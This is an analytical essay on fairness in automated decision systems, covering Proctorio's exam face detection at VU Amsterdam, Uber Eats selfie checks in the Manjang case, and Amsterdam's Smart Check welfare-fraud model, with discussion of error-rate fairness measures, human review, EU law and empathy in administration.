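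Retries make lockouts rarer but can widen the gap between groups. Suppose the software rejects 2 percent of attempts by honest members of group A and 10 percent by honest members of group B, and locks people out after three failures in a row. If each attempt is independent, the chance of a lockout is the rejection rate cubed, or 0.0008 percent for group A and 0.1 percent for group B. Group B's rejection rate is five times group A's, but its lockout rate is 125 times as high. Real attempts are not independent, because people usually retry with the same camera in the same bad light, so lockouts would be more common than this. An operator that counted only lockouts would miss the one in ten members of group B who had to try again.

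### Cheating and shared accounts

Operators have good reasons to check. Proctorio (2021) wrote in a letter to six US senators that the growth of online learning had raised questions of integrity and trust. Supporters of exam checks can also appeal to equal process, because honest students are not competing under the same rules if others can pay a friend to sit the exam.

Uber has to stop people from working on someone else's account. In November 2019, Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because unauthorised drivers had put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber Eats couriers may send a substitute, but the company wants to know who that person is. An Uber representative told BBC News that its face checks help keep users safe and include "robust human review" (*Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan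 bias case*).

### Pocornie's complaint and who had to prove what

Robin Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21, when most exams were online. Before each one, Proctorio's software used the webcam to check that somebody was present, which required detecting a face but not identifying it. Pocornie, who is Black, received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and she took her exams with a lamp shining in her face. She also said the software cut her off from the questions several times during an exam, so she had to log in again.

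Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding opinions on discrimination. A complainant there must first present facts that make discrimination plausible, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. In December 2022 the Institute found in an interim opinion that Pocornie had presented enough facts. According to the Institute's press release, which appears in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), she was the first person to do this in a case about an algorithm.

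The Institute relied on both sides' agreement that the software had sometimes given Pocornie trouble, and on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. General research would not normally establish what happened to one student, but the EU's Court of Justice allows people to use more general data when, like Pocornie, they have no effective way to examine the software. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that a lack of transparency can itself help to shift the burden of proof. Pocornie had an error message to alert her to a problem, but the paper also notes that people often never discover that an algorithm has treated them worse.

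VU Amsterdam replied that Proctorio had denied any bias and that an outside study supported the company. It said its own log data showed no unusual trouble for Pocornie. It also blamed her internet connection and pointed out that no other student had complained about skin colour, as Erasmus Magazine reported in *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022). The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a student who sees "room too dark" may blame the room. The Institute found that the university had not compared her closely enough with other students, and that nobody could check the study because it was not public. It gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

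A Dutch minister's answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022) shows that VU Amsterdam had relied on the supplier's confidential study. The university had the login records and Proctorio had the software tests, so neither Pocornie nor the university that imposed the check on her could see all the evidence.

### Why the final opinion went the other way

In October 2023 the Institute decided that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the Institute's finding that she "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students". It attributed one slow login and a restart to causes such as a poor connection or her glasses. The Institute left open whether Proctorio might discriminate in other situations.

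The university had submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analysed the report for the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that it did not prove the software was free of bias. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticises the Institute for looking at her case in isolation rather than at how the software works in general.

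A few days before the opinion, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published its own test, in which Proctorio's software was worst at detecting Black faces. The company had refused to show RTL its third-party audit. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) quotes several academics who thought the results confirmed Pocornie's point, and Proctorio's objection that none of the test images came from a webcam. The objection has some merit, because software can perform differently on portraits than on webcam images of students, but Proctorio could have addressed the doubt by publishing the audit.

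RTL's finding and the Institute's are compatible. Suppose the software fails to find 3 percent of white students' faces and 6 percent of Black students' faces under the same conditions. Half of the failures among Black students would have happened even at the white students' rate, and no one can tell from a single failure which half it belongs to. If the student wears glasses, the university can also blame the glasses. Under a procedure that reviews one student at a time, the university can therefore clear the software in every case even though it is biased overall.

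Proctorio says its logs show that Pocornie got into each of her 15 exams within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes, when she agreed in a support chat that her glasses were the problem. The company concludes that she never needed more than two attempts, because no other exam had a chat transcript, but she could have tried again without asking for help. Even if the timings are right, they don't record what she did to get in that quickly. A student who has learned to set up a lamp before every exam will pass quickly, and her log will look like everyone else's.

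Pocornie said that she had to take exams with a light in her face and her white fellow students did not. The Institute's finding does not contradict her account of her own exams, and nobody seems to have counted which other students needed a lamp. Under distributive fairness, the lamp is an unequal burden even if the error rates are equal. The implied message may matter as well as the inconvenience, because a student whose computer cannot detect her face has some reason to think that the people who tested the software did not consider her.

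### Seven months without an answer

The university did lose on how it handled the complaint. Its student ombudsman would not take the case or direct the student to anyone who would, so she had to go to several bodies before the university looked into it, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). VU Amsterdam took seven months to begin looking into the complaint. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* reports that the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination.

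The university's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), is milder. It apologises that the student "felt unheard" and mentions only a lack of sufficient care. The difference matters legally because, in the Institute's view, the ban on discrimination also covers how an employer handles a complaint about it, as the law firm Law & More explains in *Discrimination in recruitment*. The Institute evidently took the same approach to a university, so Pocornie could be wrong about the software and still be a victim of discrimination.

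The Institute did not fault VU Amsterdam for buying the software without testing it for bias, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. Going without a test is understandable in the first weeks of a lockdown, but less so for a whole academic year. In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, Olsen, who founded and runs Proctorio, then announced that the company was ending its contract with the university over the handling of the complaint. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences had already decided in 2021 to stop nearly all online monitoring of exams from the 2022–23 academic year, according to its *Online Proctoring* page.

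### Manjang's selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it told him he had failed a face check. He replied that he had not shared his account and that the algorithm seemed to be racist. He said this was probably why he had to photograph himself "multiple times a day", and he asked for a person to look at the pictures. The next morning Uber confirmed its decision, citing continued mismatches.

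He sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Uber then gave a different explanation, set out in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022). Uber said couriers could choose whether a computer or people compared their selfies. If they chose people, a selfie failed only if at least two of three reviewers rejected it. If they chose the computer and it rejected the selfie, three reviewers checked it anyway.

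Uber said Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose to have a computer check 36 of his photos, all of which passed, and to have people check the other seven, one of which failed on 1 December. Uber asked him to register a substitute, and recorded a first failure when he did not. In late April its systems flagged four login attempts whose times and places suggested that more than one person was using the account. Uber said this triggered the deactivation.

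On this account, the computer recognised Manjang every time and the human reviewers made the mistake. Uber later recovered the December selfie and decided that it was dark but probably showed him. Requiring two votes out of three protects a courier from one careless reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10 percent of honest couriers, and their mistakes were independent, at least two would wrongly reject the same honest courier only 2.8 percent of the time. But three people looking at the same dark photograph are likely to make the same mistake. Manjang's barrister added that people find it harder to recognise faces of another race, and asked who the reviewers were and how Uber had trained them.

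No court tested Uber's version of events. In *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which helped to fund the courier's claim, still attributes his removal to a failed recognition check and an automated process.

### The photographs missing from the record

Uber asked the tribunal to throw the claim out, arguing that its records proved Manjang had never failed a computer check. He answered that the records were incomplete because they left out selfies the app had rejected before requesting another. Uber's witness replied that no check took place if a selfie was unclear, so the attempt did not count as a failure and could not lead to deactivation.

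That answers the complaint about deactivation but not the one about effort. Forty-three checks in about seven and a half months is roughly one every five days, far fewer than the several a day Manjang described. Uncounted retries could explain part of the difference, or he may have been describing a bad spell. Only Uber could find out, but its definition of a check excluded retries. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), his other funder, argued that the number of selfies amounted to racial harassment. In an ADCU statement, James Farrar of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange said that Uber had profiled Manjang for excessive checks because of his ethnicity.

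Uber called Manjang's allegation of excessive checks "pure speculation" because he had not named any white courier who faced fewer. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) records this argument and the reply that some speculation is inevitable before a company has disclosed its documents. A courier who works alone cannot know how often the app photographs his colleagues. Manjang's lawyers had asked Uber for the pass rates of both kinds of check, which could have supported or refuted the claim.

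Under British law, someone claiming indirect discrimination must prove that a practice puts their group at a disadvantage and that it disadvantaged them too. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that they need not show why the practice has that effect. Manjang therefore did not have to explain how the software worked, though he would still have needed figures showing that it worked worse for Black couriers. Uber's lawyers also cited a ruling that a company's failure to provide information does not automatically create a presumption of discrimination, although a tribunal may infer discrimination in a suitable case.

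In July 2022 the tribunal refused to dismiss the claim, or to make the claimant pay a £1,000 deposit to continue, because it thought it unfair to decide such questions before full disclosure. It largely confirmed this after a second hearing in September 2023, and let him argue that checks by people were also discriminatory. The parties settled in March 2024, before the final hearing, which was listed for 17 days that November. As the law firm BCLP notes in *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024*, the tribunal therefore did not decide whether the software discriminated.

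### Reviewers who could not change the result

Manjang asked for a human being and got replies from several. An agent named Ken assured him that Uber would never discriminate and that it had reviewed his account. Uber later admitted that it could not establish what review, if any, had taken place. His complaint should have gone to an independent review team, but it went to support staff who had no access to the records of his face checks and could only repeat the decision politely.

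Uber restored his account on 16 September 2021, four and a half months after suspending it, but did not tell him. It had been unable to view the December selfie for privacy reasons, so it could not confirm the first failure. The company said it noticed the restoration only when it looked into the case after press reports that he planned to sue. The support staff had lacked the power to reopen the account, and by the time others at Uber did so, he had lost a summer's work on the app.

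The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this kind of review in April 2023. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued Uber in the Netherlands, where its European business is based, after it deactivated them for suspected fraud. Their cases involved fraud signals in Uber's data, not selfies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. When an exception allows such a decision, they can usually still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A company can avoid these duties by showing that a person really made the decision.

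Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human part in the decisions little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. It ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind the automated decisions. In related rulings the same day, it ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to give drivers more information about other automated decisions, such as how the apps allocate work.

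The court's test concerns what reviewers can do in practice. A reviewer with ten seconds, one dark photograph and no contact with the courier has little basis for disagreeing with the system, even if the company's handbook allows it. The three people who rejected Manjang's December selfie had real power over the outcome, but made a mistake that a brighter photograph or a short phone call might have prevented. Reviewers need enough evidence to know when to overturn a result, as well as the authority to do it.

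### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes several of these points legal duties for companies that organise work through an app. It bars them from identifying workers by searching a database of faces, but allows a one-to-one check against a worker's own picture.

| Point in the process | What the directive requires |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | A human being must decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account |
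| Overseers | Staff who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and protection from dismissal for doing so |
| Notice | The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect |
| Review | The worker can ask for a review, and the company must give a precise written answer within two weeks |
| Correction | If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must put it right within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay compensation |

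Manjang could not have used these rules, since Britain has left the EU, but they would have helped with much of what went wrong. Uber gave him two explanations on the first evening and a third in its defence to his claim, and he waited months for a decision that the directive would have required within weeks. But the directive does not guarantee a hearing before a suspension. A courier may learn the reasons on the day the work stops and then go unpaid during the review. For suspected account sharing, a company could reasonably answer that waiting would leave a stranger delivering to people's homes. That argument supports a brief suspension better than a two-week one, because a video call could establish who is holding the phone.

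Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, couriers there generally cannot use the directive to bring a claim against a private company, because it binds only governments. They can still rely on the GDPR, but would have to argue, as the drivers in Amsterdam did, that no human had really made the decision.

The directive also partly addresses the missing data. At least every two years, companies must evaluate how decisions made with their automated systems affect workers, including their equal treatment, and share the results with workers' representatives. The usefulness of these evaluations will depend on what the companies count. Counting only suspended accounts would miss a courier who passes every check on the third attempt, but data on rejected selfies could show whether Black couriers need more attempts than others.

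## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the people it would have checked

VU Amsterdam relied on its supplier's assurance that the exam software was unbiased. Amsterdam's city government was much more careful with Smart Check, a computer model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Officials tested the model for bias, corrected it, consulted people on benefits, tried it on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city also ran the reporters' tests on applicants' confidential data and sent back the totals.

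### What the city hoped to improve

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, call the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed during the investigation. Until 2007 the city's policy was to visit every applicant at home, which gave everyone the same process but greatly intruded on their privacy.

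Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advised the city on welfare policy, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and that the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of the Technology Review article, the city wanted the model to take over the caseworker's first selection. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much may have to pay it back.

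The city also knew how badly such systems had gone wrong elsewhere. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### From old case files to a risk score

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to learn which details of an application tended to go with a need for investigation. It used 15 details, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates each detail's contribution to the score and adds them up, so that staff can see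 what raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The old files were questionable training data because, as the city admitted, staff had used subjective judgment to decide which cases were "investigation-worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, the model could reproduce that bias, and a test that relied on similar judgments would count some of its mistakes as successes.

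### Tests that could not all be met

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens.

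These comparisons use the city's chosen test of fairness, which divides the number of people wrongly flagged in a group by all applicants in that group, not only by the innocent ones as the false alarm rate does. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on several tests, and the first two columns below follow from them. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that the city could wrongly flag 40 fewer of every thousand non-Dutch applicants without missing any more applications that needed investigation.

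| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, after the supposed correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 | 597 |
| Did not need it | 530 | 403 | 403 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 | 137 |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's test)** | **13.7%** | **17.7%** | **13.7%** |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
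| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 27.9% |

The correction satisfies the city's test, but the false alarm rates still differ, because

share wrongly flagged = false alarm rate × share of applicants who did not need investigation

The last term is 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for the others. When it differs between groups, the other two figures can both be equal across groups only if the model makes no false alarms. The gap in the share of flags that are wrong also widens, from about 6 percentage points to 12. To equalise that share as well as the city's measure, the model would have to flag 346 people per thousand in each group, 209 of them correctly. It would then find 44 percent of the Dutch applications that needed investigation, but only 35 percent of those from other applicants.

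The city chose its measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected using the share of flags that are wrong because it thought that figure was more about the model's efficiency than the model's effect on vulnerable groups. But the city's measure is an odd way to protect honest applicants. In the last column, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate has a 34 percent chance of being flagged, against 26 percent for a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate. The two groups count as equally burdened under the city's measure because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate.

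### Reweighting

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each old case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases involving people with a non-Western nationality needed investigation, compared with 45 of 100 involving people with a Western one. A standard version of the method counts each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, so each group contributes 52.5. It adjusts the cases that did not need investigation in the opposite direction, so each group contributes 47.5 of those. Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, and the model is less likely to rely on details that stand in for it.

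The method worked on the city's chosen measure, and the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, so the model was as likely as before to wrongly flag men. The share of flags that were wrong came to differ substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as it does in the table. Full-time parents already had a higher false alarm rate than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap too.

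Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about such effects. A model that treats migrants fairly on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or only to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. An auditor can keep dividing the groups, but as they get smaller, bias becomes harder to tell from chance.

### The live pilot

The model began scoring real applications in 2023. City documents date the pilot from April, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August. The application form told people about the model and allowed them to refuse. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, and that nobody refused. The lack of refusals is weak evidence of consent, since a person who needs money for food may worry that refusing will look suspicious.

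A flag did not automatically lead to an investigation. An employee first went through a checklist of six questions, and others then investigated and decided the application. Even so, Lighthouse found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, and that the model was hardly more likely than caseworkers to find applications that needed one. The model had been trained on files in which most cases were suspicious, so its threshold for flagging an application was probably too low, though it could easily have been raised.

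City officials described the results more favourably. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Neither account is based on a side-by-side trial, because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot. The accounts may also differ in whether they count everyone the model flagged or only those staff passed on to investigators.

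The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of this could be chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 200 people, a split of 110 women and 90 men would match the reported gap. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. The city's own analysis of bias in the pilot was inconclusive.

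In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### The officials' case

Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty. In her view, the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce it. Some of those who built Smart Check had a similar complaint. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that by stopping, the city was choosing to return to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased.

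Officials had good reasons to try the model. Before the pilot, they wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. They also hoped to spare honest applicants an unpleasant investigation and to stop overpayments before they turned into debts. A model can be tested on thousands of old cases and corrected for everyone at once, whereas the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

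The argument is strong if all that matters is whether the model or people make fewer and more evenly spread mistakes. Rejecting a model for a bias that the city tolerates in people would then make little sense. The argument is a weaker answer to the benefit recipients the city consulted, because they had objected to more than mistakes.

### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city on welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

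Part of the council's objection concerned errors and bias. The model used applicants' year of birth at the time, and the council argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The developers removed age and several other details. Consultation improved the model in this case, though a bias test might have led the developers to the same change.

The rest of the council's objection was about suspicion, and removing a few variables could not resolve it. The council argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

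Officials could fairly reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that the model was meant to flag all serious errors, most of which are not fraud. But if 3 percent of the pilot's applications were fraudulent, about 47 were, so at least 88 percent of the 408 people flagged had not committed fraud. Smart Check also changed the grounds for suspicion. A caseworker may notice that the figures in an application do not add up, while the model could raise an applicant's score because other people with similar housing or benefit histories had made mistakes.

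If Smart Check never flagged an honest applicant, the complaint about bias would be much weaker, but the council could still ask why the city put so much effort into finding what recipients had done wrong. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" She and other advocates thought the city should deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the constant demand for paperwork and recipients' distrust. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

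That distrust goes back decades. In 1984 a welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked at the office secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling by governments weakens trust in institutions and harms the presumption of innocence. The second claim is more convincing as a description of how a check feels than as a legal argument, because checking an application does not mean accusing the applicant of a crime.

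The city came to accept much of the complaint about distrust. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, wrote that social security had become too dominated by distrust and control. It planned to start treating an application as a request for help and to report each year how many people felt properly treated. The letter also gives some evidence in the officials' favour from surveys in which 81 to 93 percent of welfare applicants gave satisfactory marks or better for friendliness, respect and trust in the city. These surveys cannot include people who were too wary to apply, but they suggest that not everyone the council spoke for shared its distrust.

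### Okin and the view from each position

Officials with steady salaries and tidy records might easily satisfy Gary Marx's golden rule. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin asked for a more demanding kind of imagination. Rawls described the people behind the veil of ignorance as mutually disinterested, each trying to do as well as possible for herself. Okin argued in 1989 that this description hides what the exercise requires. Someone who does not know who she will be cannot simply pursue her own interests, because she does not know what they are. She has to consider an arrangement from every person's position in turn, which takes strong empathy and a willingness to listen to people very different from her.

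Okin was responding to feminist writers who contrasted an ethics of care with an ethics of justice. She thought they exaggerated the contrast because, as she read Rawls, his theory of justice already depends on caring about other people. Her reading also partly answers Van Nood and Yeomans's objection that the veil assumes people share the same basic wants. If the person behind it must listen to others, she can learn that their wants differ from hers.

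For Smart Check, the exercise includes the honest applicant whose rent is due while investigators look through her bank records. It also includes someone who misunderstands a form, is overpaid for a year and then has to repay the money. An early check would spare the second person that debt. Empathy therefore does not automatically favour the Participation Council. The officials who hoped to keep 125 people out of debt collection also showed some empathy.

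Alison Jaggar, another feminist philosopher, argued in a 1993 essay on consent that imagining what people would agree to in a discussion is no substitute for discussion with actual people. Those who do the imagining can too easily supply the answers themselves. Amsterdam's officials imagined that an applicant's main fear was a wrongful investigation, and they designed their fairness test around it. When they asked the council, they learned that recipients also resented being under suspicion at all.

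De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He may have been right about how it would vote, but the city needed to understand recipients' fear of investigators, and a designer who treats that fear as an obstacle to sensible discussion will not learn from it.

### Empathy as a duty of government

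In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás treats empathy as something closer to an administrative rule. She defines it as the ability to relate to others and understand a situation from several perspectives. People make mistakes on complicated government forms. An official who sees the circumstances can forgive an honest mistake, but an automated system usually cannot. On her account, governments must design forms and algorithms for people with different skills and offer help before a decision is made. Afterwards, they must forgive some mistakes made in good faith and give vulnerable people a second chance.

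By this standard, it mattered a good deal how the city would treat people after Smart Check flagged them. Finding a mistake early is kind if an employee then helps the applicant correct it, but threatening if the city treats the applicant as a fraudster. According to the city's draft letter, Dutch social security law counts every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. Amsterdam planned to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes and to reduce its fines. These changes would probably have done more than another round of reweighting to make Smart Check less frightening.

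Malgieri (2025), in *Scalable Fairness*, argues that duties of fairness should grow with the power one party has over another, and that they are greatest for the state, which people depend on for welfare. Malgieri suggests bringing empathy into the fundamental rights assessments that organisations carry out before using a risky system. Assessors would imagine themselves in a vulnerable person's position and consider her social and cultural circumstances. Amsterdam completed a human rights assessment. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, welcomed the city's "many protocols" but worried that they obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. An assessment can prompt officials to take someone else's view, but it cannot make them reconsider a project they have already decided to pursue.

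### Error ratios as evidence of care

The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King offer a way to connect empathy with error counts. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment* (2023), they argue that fairness depends on whether a decision-maker cares equally about people in different groups, and that unequal outcomes are not unfair in themselves. People have reason to resent a decision-maker who cares less about them. Nobody can observe concern directly, so Babic and Johnson King look for it in how willing the decision-maker is to risk one kind of error to avoid another.

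A city that weighs the two errors should investigate an application when

chance it needs investigation × harm of missing it > chance it does not × harm of a needless investigation

If Smart Check's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 would imply that the city considered a needless investigation about 1.27 times as bad as a missed case (0.56 ÷ 0.44). A city that used 0.56 for Dutch applicants and 0.40 for everyone else would be treating needless investigations of non-Dutch applicants as less serious. Those applicants would have good reason to resent this, even if some measure of outcomes came out equal.

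The actual ratio of false alarms to missed cases is a less reliable sign. For every 100 cases it missed in each group, the original model wrongly flagged about 52 Dutch applicants and 73 non-Dutch ones. The model applied the same threshold to everybody, so this difference need not reflect less concern for innocent non-Dutch applicants. When more applications in one group need investigation, that group's scores tend to be higher, and the same threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to examine how the city set the threshold and labelled the old cases, though the explanation may be innocent.

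Under the equal-care view, it also matters which groups the city chose to examine. The city's developers corrected the model's bias against migrants but not its bias against men. A spokesperson confirmed that the city had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis, although Lighthouse found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. No one had to dislike parents for this to happen. After the childcare benefits scandal, officials had good reason to think first of migrants, and they gave other groups less attention.

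### Batson's experiments on favouritism

Empathy can itself cause this kind of unequal attention. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) had participants listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. They asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. Participants could then move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. About a third of the objective group did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

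In another experiment, participants assigned a pleasant or an unpleasant task to two other people. Those who felt empathy for one person were more likely to favour that person, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair. Batson and his colleagues concluded that empathy and justice are separate motives that can conflict.

An Amsterdam caseworker who feels sorry for an articulate applicant might skip a check that she would impose on someone who is harder to talk to. If she finds it easier to imagine the lives of people who share her language and background, her empathy could make her decisions more biased. A model that applies the same calculation to every application at least avoids this source of bias.

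One reply is that empathy must extend to everyone affected, as Okin required. Batson's participants heard from Sheri but not from the children she overtook, and also imagining the feelings of a sicker child further down the list might have made them less likely to favour her. The reply is sound, but nobody can vividly imagine the lives of the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in Amsterdam, let alone the taxpayers who support them. Even an official who could do so would still have to decide how to weigh one person's delayed payment against another's debt. Empathy helps her see what is at stake for each of them, but she needs a principle such as equal concern to decide between them.

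Batson's experiments produced sympathy for one person, but empathy in the broader sense does not require such sympathy. A designer can ask what a flag would mean for a single parent, a refugee or a pensioner without becoming attached to any of them. Empathy is therefore safer when designing general rules than when deciding about individual applicants.

Another reply is that asking people is better than imagining their perspective. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) reported 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when told to take their perspective. Participants predicted things such as a stranger's emotions or a spouse's preferences. Taking the other person's perspective did not consistently make them more accurate, though it sometimes made them more confident. In the last experiment, talking to the other person improved their accuracy.

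Consultation can also favour some people over others, because officials hear only from those who take part. The Participation Council included experienced campaigners such as van der Vliet, who may not have represented the views of a recent migrant applying for welfare for the first time. A survey of applicants could have reached more people, but it would have missed the objection about suspicion if it had covered only error rates.

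The people the city consults also need some power over what happens next. The Participation Council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the pilot a year after the council had told it to stop. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024 and later set up a new advisory council on welfare, which also can only advise. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new council has at most twelve seats, and welfare clients or representatives of their organisations must hold at least six.

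## Measuring procedural fairness in people's judgments and in software

Amsterdam could say how often Smart Check wrongly flagged people in each group, but it had no comparable figure for the fairness of the procedure. Researchers have tried to measure procedural fairness in two ways. Psychologists ask people how fair a procedure seemed, and computer scientists examine how a model makes its decisions.

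### Voice before and after a decision

In the early 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged hearings in a laboratory. In one experiment, students competed in a business game and then faced a hearing over an accusation of foul play. Some had an adversarial hearing, as in an American court, where each side's lawyer presented its case. Others had an inquisitorial hearing, closer to practice in much of continental Europe, where a single investigator working for the judge presented the evidence for both sides. Students rated the adversarial hearing as fairer, whether the verdict went for or against them.

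Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, meaning the chance to choose and present evidence, from control over the decision, which the judge kept in both kinds of hearing. Their theory suggests that people value control over the process only because it helps make the outcome fair. If so, they should place no value on a chance to speak after the decision has been made.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how having a say affects judgments of fairness in 1990 by setting students a target for a scheduling task. Some students could give their views before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when nothing they said could change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

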